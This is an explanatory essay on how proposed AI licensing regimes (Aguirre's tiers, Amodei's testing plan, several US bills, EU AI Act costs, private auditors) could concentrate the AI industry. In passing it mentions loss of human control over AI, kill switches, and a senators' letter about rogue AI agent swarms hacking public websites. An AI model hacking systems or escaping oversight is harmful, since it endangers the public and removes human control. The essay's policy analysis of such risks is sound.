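# How licensing powerful AI could entrench large developers

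## What the proposals would require, and who builds powerful AI now

Proposals for AI licensing would require developers to get official permission before they train, release or use a powerful AI model. Most proposals add other rules. Some limit how much computation may go into a model. Many require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The strictest would ban or delay highly autonomous general AI and license the powerful tools that remain. Supporters want to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Critics reply that only a few large companies, or companies that a state favours, could meet the conditions, and that they would then control the most powerful tools anyone may legally own.

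The rules mostly measure models by computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Regulators use FLOP to measure the work of training a model, and FLOP per second to measure how fast it later runs. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which extra duties apply, and a compute cap is an amount no one may exceed.

### Tool AI and Aguirre's four measures

A detailed plan of the strict type comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* centres on three properties of an AI system, which its *Appendixes* define. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without significant human oversight. It is strongly general if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained to do. It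 is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre calls a system with all three properties artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Tool AI is AI that stays under human control because it lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high capability. Aguirre's examples in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* include the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow, and a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. A tool can still be dangerous, and Aguirre expects that managing systems with two of these properties will take major effort.

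The line around Tool AI was easier to draw when Aguirre wrote. The appendixes class GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, as general but not autonomous. By September 2026, two US senators were writing to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites", in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). So some of the leading developers' current products probably count as Tool AI and others don't, and a lot would depend on who classifies them.

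Aguirre's regime has four parts, all in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. One would require developers to report to a regulator the computation used for every model above 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^18 FLOP per second of operation, through quarterly estimates at first and later with cryptographic proof. The total would include data preparation and fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one (a technique called distillation), the large model's training would count too. A newcomer that distils a leading model could therefore cross a threshold with very little computing of its own.

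Aguirre also proposes a hard cap above the reporting threshold. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into producing any model output, and no model could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. The US government would first ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed the limit, then negotiate an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Security features in the chips would help enforce the cap by requiring large clusters to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The cap would constrain the richest developers first, so it could either increase or reduce competition.

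The liability measure relies on the fear of lawsuits. Anyone who builds or operates a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any responsible party. Executives and board members would be personally responsible for gross negligence. Systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable would get a safe harbour, where ordinary fault-based liability applies. To claim one, a developer would generally need a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. For small models that use no more than a tenth of the computing allowed by the caps, or 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second, the developer would only need to supply credible estimates of its computing.

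The last part is the licence itself, in five risk tiers.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus features such as a kill switch that no one can remove |
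| RT-4 | Anything above the caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Tool AI occupies the tiers from RT-0 to RT-2, and the burden on toolmakers jumps at RT-2, where national authorities must approve the safety case and the audits "wherever the model can be used". A company with customers in thirty countries might need thirty approvals, unless the international bodies that Aguirre also proposes harmonised them. A developer could release AGI below the cap after proving that the risk is bounded, and Aguirre hopes that liability will keep companies from trying before they can prove this.

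### A licence, or a power to block

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a looser system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei also wants protections against political favouritism in these decisions, and he does not call for a licence to train models.

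The proposal is designed to exempt small companies. The framework that accompanied Amodei's essay (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds fines that scale with a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

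The aviation comparison is inexact. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, which is a form of licensing. Under Amodei's plan, the developer must submit to tests but can release the model unless the government blocks it. The difference matters when an agency is slow, understaffed or undecided, because its inaction keeps a model off the market only if a licence is required. A company with large revenues can wait through a long delay, but a newcomer that depends on investors' money may not survive it.

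Only one of the main proposals in Congress in autumn 2026 clearly creates a licence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled that bill on 23 September. Companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Advanced development would pause until the department had written its rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

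*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition does not require autonomy, so the ban could cover a passive, expert-level, general model that Aguirre would license as a tool. The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it.

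The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, gives the government a power to block and attaches licences to the inspectors. It grew up alongside other plans: Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, records that the same two members had a draft called the Great American AI Act in circulation in early June, when the White House issued an executive order on AI and OpenAI published a blueprint of its own. Duties under the later bill rise with size, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

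- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations publishes a report on the model's capabilities and risks and notifies the government of critical safety incidents.
- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenues above $50 million, must publish and follow a risk framework and pay for an annual audit.
- At $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, the developer must retain a federally licensed verification organisation, which can inspect its records at any time.

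The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by outcomes such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. These provisions would not require a newcomer to wait for permission. The officer in charge could raise the size thresholds by rule, which would exempt more small developers as costs grow. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, referred to House committees on 23 July and still pending there.

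In the Senate, the majority leader John Thune, the commerce committee's chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill without publishing a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a "duty of care", which would oblige companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block unsafe releases, and companies could contest such a block in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. That resembles a safety case on request, though companies would not need one simply to enter the market. The talks had stopped by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,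 2026) reported that no committee would act before the November election, and that Cruz pointed to the post-election session.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 and pressed for a vote on it in September 2026. Under the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), no one could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that hands over what the department requests and sits the tests may release the model whatever the result. It has no exemption based on revenue, so a start-up above the threshold would have the same duty as Google, and publishing an open-source model counts as deployment. The programme would also have to recommend permanent oversight,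 including licensing requirements, within 360 days. Unusually, the bill lists a significant erosion of economic competition among the harms that the tests should look for.

Two further proposals do not fully settle whether developers would need permission. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models at least 21 days in advance, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards, with continuous testing and independent audits to check compliance. The framework contains no bill text, and a committee aide told Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that enforcement would be decided in later discussions.

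None of these proposals had become law when Congress left for the election. Solender reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, planned no action before the election, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had passed. A federal licence for developers is therefore some way off, and a requirement to test, perhaps with a reserve power to block, looks more likely.

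### The market before any licence

Very few companies train models at or near today's highest capability. In an account of the Senate talks, Stan names three in the United States: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law, also counts Meta among the active rivals.

At a conference in August 2026, FTC chairman Ferguson called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models arriving almost weekly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw the danger among their suppliers instead, where a monopolist in chips, energy or construction could squeeze the developers who depend on it. When pressed on whether four or five major developers were enough, he gave no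 number and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling.

Frequent releases are good evidence of rivalry among the companies already in the market. They are weak evidence that a new company could join them, since every firm Ferguson named is an incumbent, a developer already established before any licensing rule takes effect. The remark about falling costs bears more directly on entry, and some arithmetic helps to judge it. Nvidia's H100, a chip in wide use for training since 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. If an hour on one chip rents for $2, the thresholds in the proposals translate roughly as follows:

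| Training computation | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (Aguirre's reporting line) | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (FRONTIER Act, Hawley and Blumenthal) | 70 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 700 million | $1.4 billion |

These are order-of-magnitude figures for a single successful run. Newer chips do the same work for less money, which fits Ferguson's remark. But the figures leave out salaries, data, failed experiments and the computing needed to serve customers, which push a leading developer's budget far higher. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of development spending in three years, which suggests how large these budgets could be. The cost of matching the previous year's best model can fall every year even as the cost of building a new best model rises.

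A newcomer can avoid much of the expense by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by months rather than years, which is close enough to support many businesses that adapt models for particular customers. They are less useful to a company trying to compete with the leading developers, because it would start behind them and depend on someone else to keep publishing models.

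### How much a rule adds

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. If *n* firms hold equal shares, the index is 10,000/*n*, and unequal shares make it higher. A market held entirely by five developers would therefore score at least 2,000, and one held by three at least 3,333. Under the merger guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Smaller developers hold some of the market for AI models, which lowers the true figure. The figure also depends on whether the market is defined as chatbot subscriptions, sales to businesses or everything together. An industry can be ferociously competitive in Ferguson's sense and still be highly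 concentrated by this measure.

A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that a new competitor must bear and that established firms avoid, have already paid or can spread over more sales. Suppose a safety programme costs $20 million a year whatever the size of the company. A developer with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the programme, while one with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. But the wording of the rule matters as much as its cost. If the duty begins only at $1 billion of spending, the small company pays nothing and only the large one bears the cost. Rules can even lower a barrier, as when one federal standard replaces several state laws that each require separate legal work.

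Computing costs and scale already keep the number of leading developers small, so counting firms after a licensing law passes would show little about the law's effect. The test for any rule is how much concentration it adds beyond what costs and scale alone would have produced. Suppose five developers have equal sales, which gives a concentration index of 2,000. After a licensing requirement takes effect, two leave and the other three divide the sales equally, which raises the index to 3,333. If one of the two was about to run out of money anyway, the market without the requirement would have had four equal firms and an index of 2,500, so the requirement accounts for 833 points of the 1,333-point rise.

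### Why control of tools matters under a ban

*Engineering the future* predicts that Tool AI would remain an enormous industry under a ban on autonomous general AI, and Aguirre still considers the concentration of power in companies or governments a real concern. With the strongest systems illegal, the best licensed tools would be the best AI that anyone could lawfully use, and no rival could overtake their owners by building something more autonomous.

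Some of those tools would matter a great deal. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A system for finding such flaws could be narrow and closely supervised, but whoever controlled it would still choose who learned of them first. Amodei warns of AI that sifts widely available information to infer the most private details of every citizen's life. If such a system only reads and infers, and people decide what to do with the results, it lacks autonomy and counts as Tool AI. Aguirre expects AI assistants to replace search engines and social media feeds as the main way companies persuade and sell to people, which would give a handful of assistant makers considerable influence over what the public reads and buys.

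Aguirre defends the regime by arguing that the alternative would concentrate power more. AGI could replace whole groups of workers and officials, so a company or government that controlled it would need far fewer people's cooperation. If nobody controlled it, power would pass to the machines. On that view, today's market of four or five competing developers would not last without a ban, and some extra concentration among toolmakers is worth accepting. A reader who thinks AGI is distant or controllable will compare the regime with today's market and find the extra concentration much harder to justify.

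## The cost of a licence and a safety case

How much a licence would concentrate the AI industry depends largely on what it costs applicants, and on whether small applicants pay less than large ones. The United States has never licensed AI developers, so the nearest evidence comes from the European Union's AI Act and state laws in New York and California. The AI Act imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

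### From risk assessment to renewal

An application would begin with a risk assessment. The developer would work out which rules apply, list the ways the system could do serious harm, and estimate how likely and how bad each one is. Broader systems take more work to assess, so a ten-person company with a general model has as many hazards to consider as Google does, while the maker of a narrow tool has few. Even finding out which rules apply can require legal help. When the European Commission asked small companies what they found hard about the AI Act, the most common answer was uncertainty over its scope, given by 30% of them, according to a Commission staff document from November 2025.

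The next step is evaluation, in which testers try to find out whether the model can, for example, break into a network unaided or help a novice make a pathogen. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of this work under the toughest draft of the AI Act then in negotiation. The non-profit, which wanted stricter rules, assumed that testing a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would take five extra staff three months, and that each tenfold rise in computation would add a third to the time.

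| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Training computation rises a hundredfold between the two columns, but the cost of compliance rises by only 72%, so most of that cost is fixed. The percentages in the bottom row depend on The Future Society's assumptions that every developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million on staff. They also leave out the adversarial testing that leading companies already did. A start-up that rents its chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run for about $1.4 million, so the compliance cost of €823,662 would add more than half to its computing bill. It would also have to hire testers if it had none.

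Security is harder to price. The Future Society gives no separate figure for it, although the draft required cybersecurity. A licensed developer would probably have to show that thieves could not copy the model's trained parameters and that its own staff could not misuse them. The defences needed depend mostly on how badly an attacker wants the model, so a small company with a valuable model needs much the same defences as a big one. Established developers have already paid for some of this. For example, Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

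The evidence then goes into the written safety case, which opens with a claim, for example that releasing the model will not raise the risk of a biological attack above a stated level. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones that can be checked and supports each with test results or other evidence. It might argue that the model is incapable of the harm, or that safeguards would stop anyone who tried to cause it. Incapability is usually cheaper to show, because a weak model fails tests of dangerous capabilities, and this helps newcomers whose models trail the leaders. A developer that publishes its model's weights has a harder job, because others can remove the safeguards.

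Writing the documents costs much less than setting up the quality management system behind them, meaning a company's written procedures and records for designing, testing and correcting its products. The Commission estimated in 2021 that the documents would cost €20,000 to €30,000 for one high-risk system, a figure The Future Society used. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2021) estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, so five years of upkeep would cost more than setting it up.

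Those figures set off a dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, said a small business could expect to pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, roughly the sum of the top CEPS figure and a year's maintenance. CEPS objected that a company pays the full amount only if it doesn't already have a quality system, and that later products cost less. Commission staff had left quality systems out of their own estimate, arguing that most companies making AI already had one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Leaving them out may be fair when measuring the average burden, but not when measuring a barrier to entry, because the companies without a quality system are mostly new.

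Published estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act vary widely. The Commission's original estimate was about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats an earlier figure of €400,000 and adds an upper estimate of 17% of development costs. Commission staff conceded in November 2025 that no reliable calculation existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

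*Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists BSI's prices for outside audits under the AI Act. BSI, a British certification company, was still working towards official designation as an assessor. Suppose it needs ten days to assess a quality system and ten more to assess a product's technical documents. A client with one site would pay €6,535 to apply, €23,900 and €43,560 for the two assessments, and €2,720 for a year of certificate management, or €76,715 in all. The application fee rises only to €10,890 for a client with more than a hundred sites. A client that wants a more predictable timetable can book a "dedicated" review of the documents at €10,925 a day instead of €4,356. In this example that adds €65,690, which a large company can easily pay to protect a launch date.

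An audit also takes up the developer's time. Managers negotiate its terms, lawyers oversee what the auditors see, and staff attend interviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review, and may be too high for smaller companies. The audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends would go beyond checking documents and give auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would also cover a company that significantly extends someone else's model, so a newcomer that started from an open-weight model might still face the expense.

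After the audit, the regulator reviews the application while the applicant answers questions and waits. The regulator also needs funding. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot initiative under which a state commission would certify leading AI companies every year. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The companies would generally cover this through tiered registration fees, a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue, and penalties. Unlike nearly all the other costs in the process, the revenue charge grows with the company.

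Developers repeat part of the work when they renew a licence. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable models, will require developers to write a safety framework and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading chatbots how many hours it would take to comply with an earlier version. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000, less than half a percent of the $100 million training cost at which that version began to apply.

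Asking chatbots for estimates is a weak method, and AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which also used it, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". The law has also changed since then. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new state office write further rules.

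Renewal costs also depend on how often a product changes. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) observes that developers update their models almost weekly. If each sizeable update reopened the safety case, companies that compete by updating quickly would pay the most.

### What a fixed cost does to entry

A standard model of competition gives a rough idea of how many firms a fixed cost drives out. Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product. If they sell *Q* units between them, the price is *a* − *bQ*, where *a* is the highest price any buyer would pay and *b* is how far the price falls with each extra unit. Each unit costs *c* to supply, and each firm must also pay a fixed cost *F* to be in the market.

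A firm that sells one more unit gains the price minus *c*, but it also pushes the price down by *b* on all the *q* units it sells. It stops expanding when the two balance:

price − *c* = *bq*

Since the firms together sell *nq* units, the price is *a* − *bnq*. Substituting this and solving for *q* gives each firm's output:

*q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1))

Each firm earns *bq* on every unit, so its profit before the fixed cost is *bq*², or (*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²). New firms keep entering until that profit only just covers *F*, which means that:

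*n* + 1 = (*a* − *c*) / √(*bF*)

The number of firms *n* thus falls as the fixed cost *F* rises, with *n* + 1 inversely proportional to √*F*. A licence that adds *K* to the fixed cost multiplies *n* + 1 by √(*F* / (*F* + *K*)).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) records Amodei's 2024 forecast that leading models would cost roughly $1 billion to train. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and compliance adds $20 million, the multiplier is √(1,000/1,020), or 0.99, so *n* + 1 falls by about 1%. In a market of five such firms, one would leave only if each firm's profit before fixed costs had previously exceeded those costs by less than 2%.

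Adding the same $20 million to the cost of a narrow tool that takes $5 million to develop gives a multiplier of √(5/25), or 0.447. In a market of 20 firms, *n* + 1 falls from 21 to 9.4, so only eight firms survive. The concentration index rises from 500 to 1,250, still below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The gap between price and unit cost more than doubles, but the number of units sold falls by only about 7%.

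A cost of $20 million is far above any of the published estimates for one product. It would take a much more demanding safety case than the AI Act requires, perhaps one closer to the guarantee that Aguirre wants for AGI. Smaller costs do less damage:

| Compliance cost | Firms left out of 20, narrow tool costing $5 million | Fall in *n* + 1, general model costing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 19 | 0.025% |
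| $1 million | 18 | 0.05% |
| $5 million | 13 | 0.25% |
| $20 million | 8 | 1% |

The Future Society's total for its smaller model is close to the $1 million row. On the published figures, a licence would push out a few toolmakers and barely affect the leading developers. It would do real harm to competition among toolmakers if the regulator's requirements cost several times more than European officials and their critics have assumed so far.

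The model leaves out delay, which can cost a small company more than the paperwork. A team of 15 people earning $200,000 each costs $250,000 a month. A 30-day review, the length of the federal one in 2026, would add about 5% to the cost of a $5 million product, but a six-month wait would add $1.5 million, or 30%. Assessors may cause delays as well as regulators. Commission staff warned that if assessors were designated late, products could be kept off the market or companies could be forced to find an assessor in another country.

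It also treats all firms as identical. Real incumbents already have quality systems and security, so a new rule adds less to their costs than to a newcomer's. The firms that leave are therefore likely to be newcomers, even when their products are better.

If a licence reassures buyers, they will pay more, which raises *a* and counteracts the effect of the licence's cost. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) argue in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that regulation can increase trust in a technology, and that an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could turn the public against AI. In the model, *a* − *c* must rise by a factor of √((*F* + *K*) / *F*) to cancel out the $20 million. For the $1 billion model that is a 1% rise, which a trusted licence could plausibly achieve, so licensing might even leave room for more leading developers. For the $5 million tool it is a 124%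 rise. A hospital might pay more than double for a diagnostic tool that it could not otherwise use, but few other buyers would.

### What incumbents already have

An established developer would have an advantage over a newcomer with the same budget. A company that has released several models has years of test results, incident reports and records of how people tried to misuse its products. It can show a regulator that a new model scores much like an older one that caused no trouble. A newcomer may have built an equally safe model but has no older one to compare it with.

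Few people know how to do the testing. The Future Society estimated the cost of internal evaluations using a top salary of €424,906 a year, which it took from an Anthropic job advertisement. European governments told the Commission that they too lacked people with the right skills and had to compete with private employers to hire them.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* compared six kinds of possible reviewer, including accountants, law firms and security auditors. Only specialist evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, had high expertise in leading AI models. But these firms had limited capacity, no experience of compliance reviews, and existing relationships with leading developers. A start-up would have to compete with more important clients for the time of the firms' small staff.

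Incumbents would probably supply the first approved safety cases, since they are best prepared to apply. A regulator with no precedents is likely to use an approved case as the template for the next one. If that case relies on a large team watching for misuse around the clock, a small developer that controls the same risk by simpler means has to explain why its application differs.

The state laws that have passed already mirror industry practice, CSIS found, and Ritchie and colleagues advise Britain to do the same. California's proposed commission would certify companies against "demonstrated best practices", which in effect means the practices of companies large enough to have demonstrated them. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes that consortia of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, develop the standards for writing safety cases. These consortia would have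 good reason to include the people who know the work best, most of whom work for incumbents.

### Exemptions and scaled fees

The simplest remedy is to exempt small developers. Under California's SB 53, only "large" developers have to publish a safety framework. The law defines these as developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

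A sharp threshold creates a problem for companies approaching it. Suppose that crossing $500 million in annual revenue brings duties costing $20 million a year. A company that keeps 10% of its sales as profit would need another $200 million in annual sales to cover that cost. It may choose to stay small, or to sell itself to an incumbent that has already paid for a compliance department. Duties that rise in several steps, as in the FRONTIER Act, reduce both incentives.

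Ball argues that a fixed computation threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that lack the means to comply, because today's most advanced model will soon be ordinary. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a moving threshold, for example one that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained. That would exempt small developers, but a model could also become exempt while remaining just as dangerous as before, unless society had built better defences in the meantime.

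Size is a poor guide to danger in some fields. An AI system for designing biological molecules can be small, cheap and hazardous, and Ritchie and colleagues propose separate measures for such tools. Aguirre's tiers avoid this problem because they ignore the size of the company, and his safe harbour for low computation covers only liability. A stock-trading program that works alone and matches human experts would therefore fall into RT-2, which requires a safety case and audits, even if a small company made it. The fall from 20 firms to eight could happen in this kind of market.

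Europe has tried to reduce these costs for smaller companies. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 let them file simplified technical documents, which assessors must accept, and run a quality system scaled to their size, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) by ACT, a trade group for small technology firms. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover now qualify. These changes apply to the largest fixed cost in the CEPS figures, so they should help more than a discount on fees would. But ACT complains that developers of general-purpose models got no relief, and that compliance for one high-risk product can still cost hundreds of thousands of euros.

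Scaling fees to company size does less to help small firms. BSI takes 20% off for the smallest companies, 15% for small ones and 10% for medium ones. In the example with ten days for each assessment, the smallest client would save about €15,000, and its internal costs would not change. Even if every part of the $20 million cost fell by 20%, the market for the $5 million tool would keep nine firms instead of eight. Charges based on revenue are fairer to newcomers. California's 0.5% charge would take at most $50,000 from a company with $10 million of sales in the state and $25 million from one with $5 billion. But these charges fund the regulator, and the applicant must still pay for its own safety case.

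### Public tests and shared templates

Governments could run some of the evaluations themselves. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). How much this would help newcomers depends on which tests the centre ran. In The Future Society's figures, outside evaluations make up 12% of the total cost for the smaller model, while outside and internal evaluations together make up 56%. If the public paid half of the $20 million in the narrow-tool example, 11 firms would survive instead of eight.

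A free test is less useful if applicants have to wait a long time for it. An agency with few testers would probably start with the most capable models. That order makes sense for safety, but it would leave small applicants waiting. Europe's sandboxes, where companies can try out products under a regulator's guidance, now give smaller firms priority. ACT says the sandboxes' value will depend on entry conditions that nobody has fully specified.

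Shared templates can reduce the cost of working out what a regulator wants. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites a public template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks, along with the safety-case work of the UK's AI Safety Institute. A small developer can copy the structure of the argument, but it still has to produce its own results.

Europe's experience suggests that common standards can affect compliance costs a good deal. The bodies drafting technical standards for the AI Act missed their August 2025 deadline. A Commission survey of companies preparing for the Act drew only 44 responses. Of those answering, 20% said their costs would be at least 80% higher without such standards, and another 27% expected an increase of 20% to 50%. A good safety case template would accept several ways of controlling each risk, so that the first approved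 case did not become the only acceptable one.

Software may eventually do much of the compliance work. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that human experts cannot check AI systems at the speed and scale the rules will require, and that developers will have little choice but to automate. If independent suppliers sell the software, a small company could rent it to do work that an incumbent now pays a department to do. If the leading developers build the software and keep it for themselves, the gap in compliance costs between them and smaller companies will widen.

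### Competing private auditors

Ball's 2025 proposal would replace a single regulator with several private ones. A government commission would license bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety standards, certify developers that choose to join, and audit them once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models, but would lose that protection if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

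Competition is meant to hold down costs, because a body that demands a lot of paperwork will lose clients to a cheaper one. Ball also expects bodies to specialise, for instance in start-ups that build agents on modified versions of other companies' models, or in open-weight developers. A specialist could write standards that fit a small company, which a national regulator with one rulebook might never do.

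Joining is voluntary, so a newcomer could enter the market without a certificate, but in practice it might need one. Ball thinks certification could matter greatly to a developer's reputation with corporate customers. If banks and hospitals buy only from certified developers, the certificate works like a licence in those markets. An uncertified newcomer would also face lawsuits from which its certified rivals were protected.

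Private auditors could compete for clients by being lenient. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that ignores violations, in which case every developer it certified would lose legal protection at once. Developers would then have reason to avoid an auditor known for leniency.

Clients of a lax certifying body risk lawsuits if it loses its licence, and this risk should deter rich companies most. Suppose a lax body saves each client $3 million a year and has a 3% chance of losing its licence in any year. A leading developer that would then face $500 million in lawsuits has an expected loss of $15 million a year, so it avoids the lax body. A start-up with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $0.6 million a year and it gains by joining. Customers may then learn to distrust the certificates that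 small companies hold, which would hurt careful start-ups too.

It is also hard to revoke the licence of an auditor with important clients. If one auditor had certified three of the leading developers, revoking its licence over one client's failure would expose all three to lawsuits, and officials might well hesitate. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct, so ordinary leniency would go unpunished.

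That kind of leniency is the more likely failure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* explains that auditors want to keep large clients, and that small auditors may feel the most pressure to do so because one client can supply much of their income. Concern for reputation discourages leniency, since companies typically look for auditors that others respect, but it also tends to favour a few big names. In 2017 the four largest accounting firms audited every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. AI auditing could become just as concentrated, and developers would then benefit little from competition among auditors.

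Ball suggests requiring auditors' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from auditors' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but the auditor would still depend on its clients for income. A government could instead collect the fees and assign an auditor to each developer. That would remove the auditor's incentive to be lenient, but also most of the price competition that makes the proposal attractive to newcomers.

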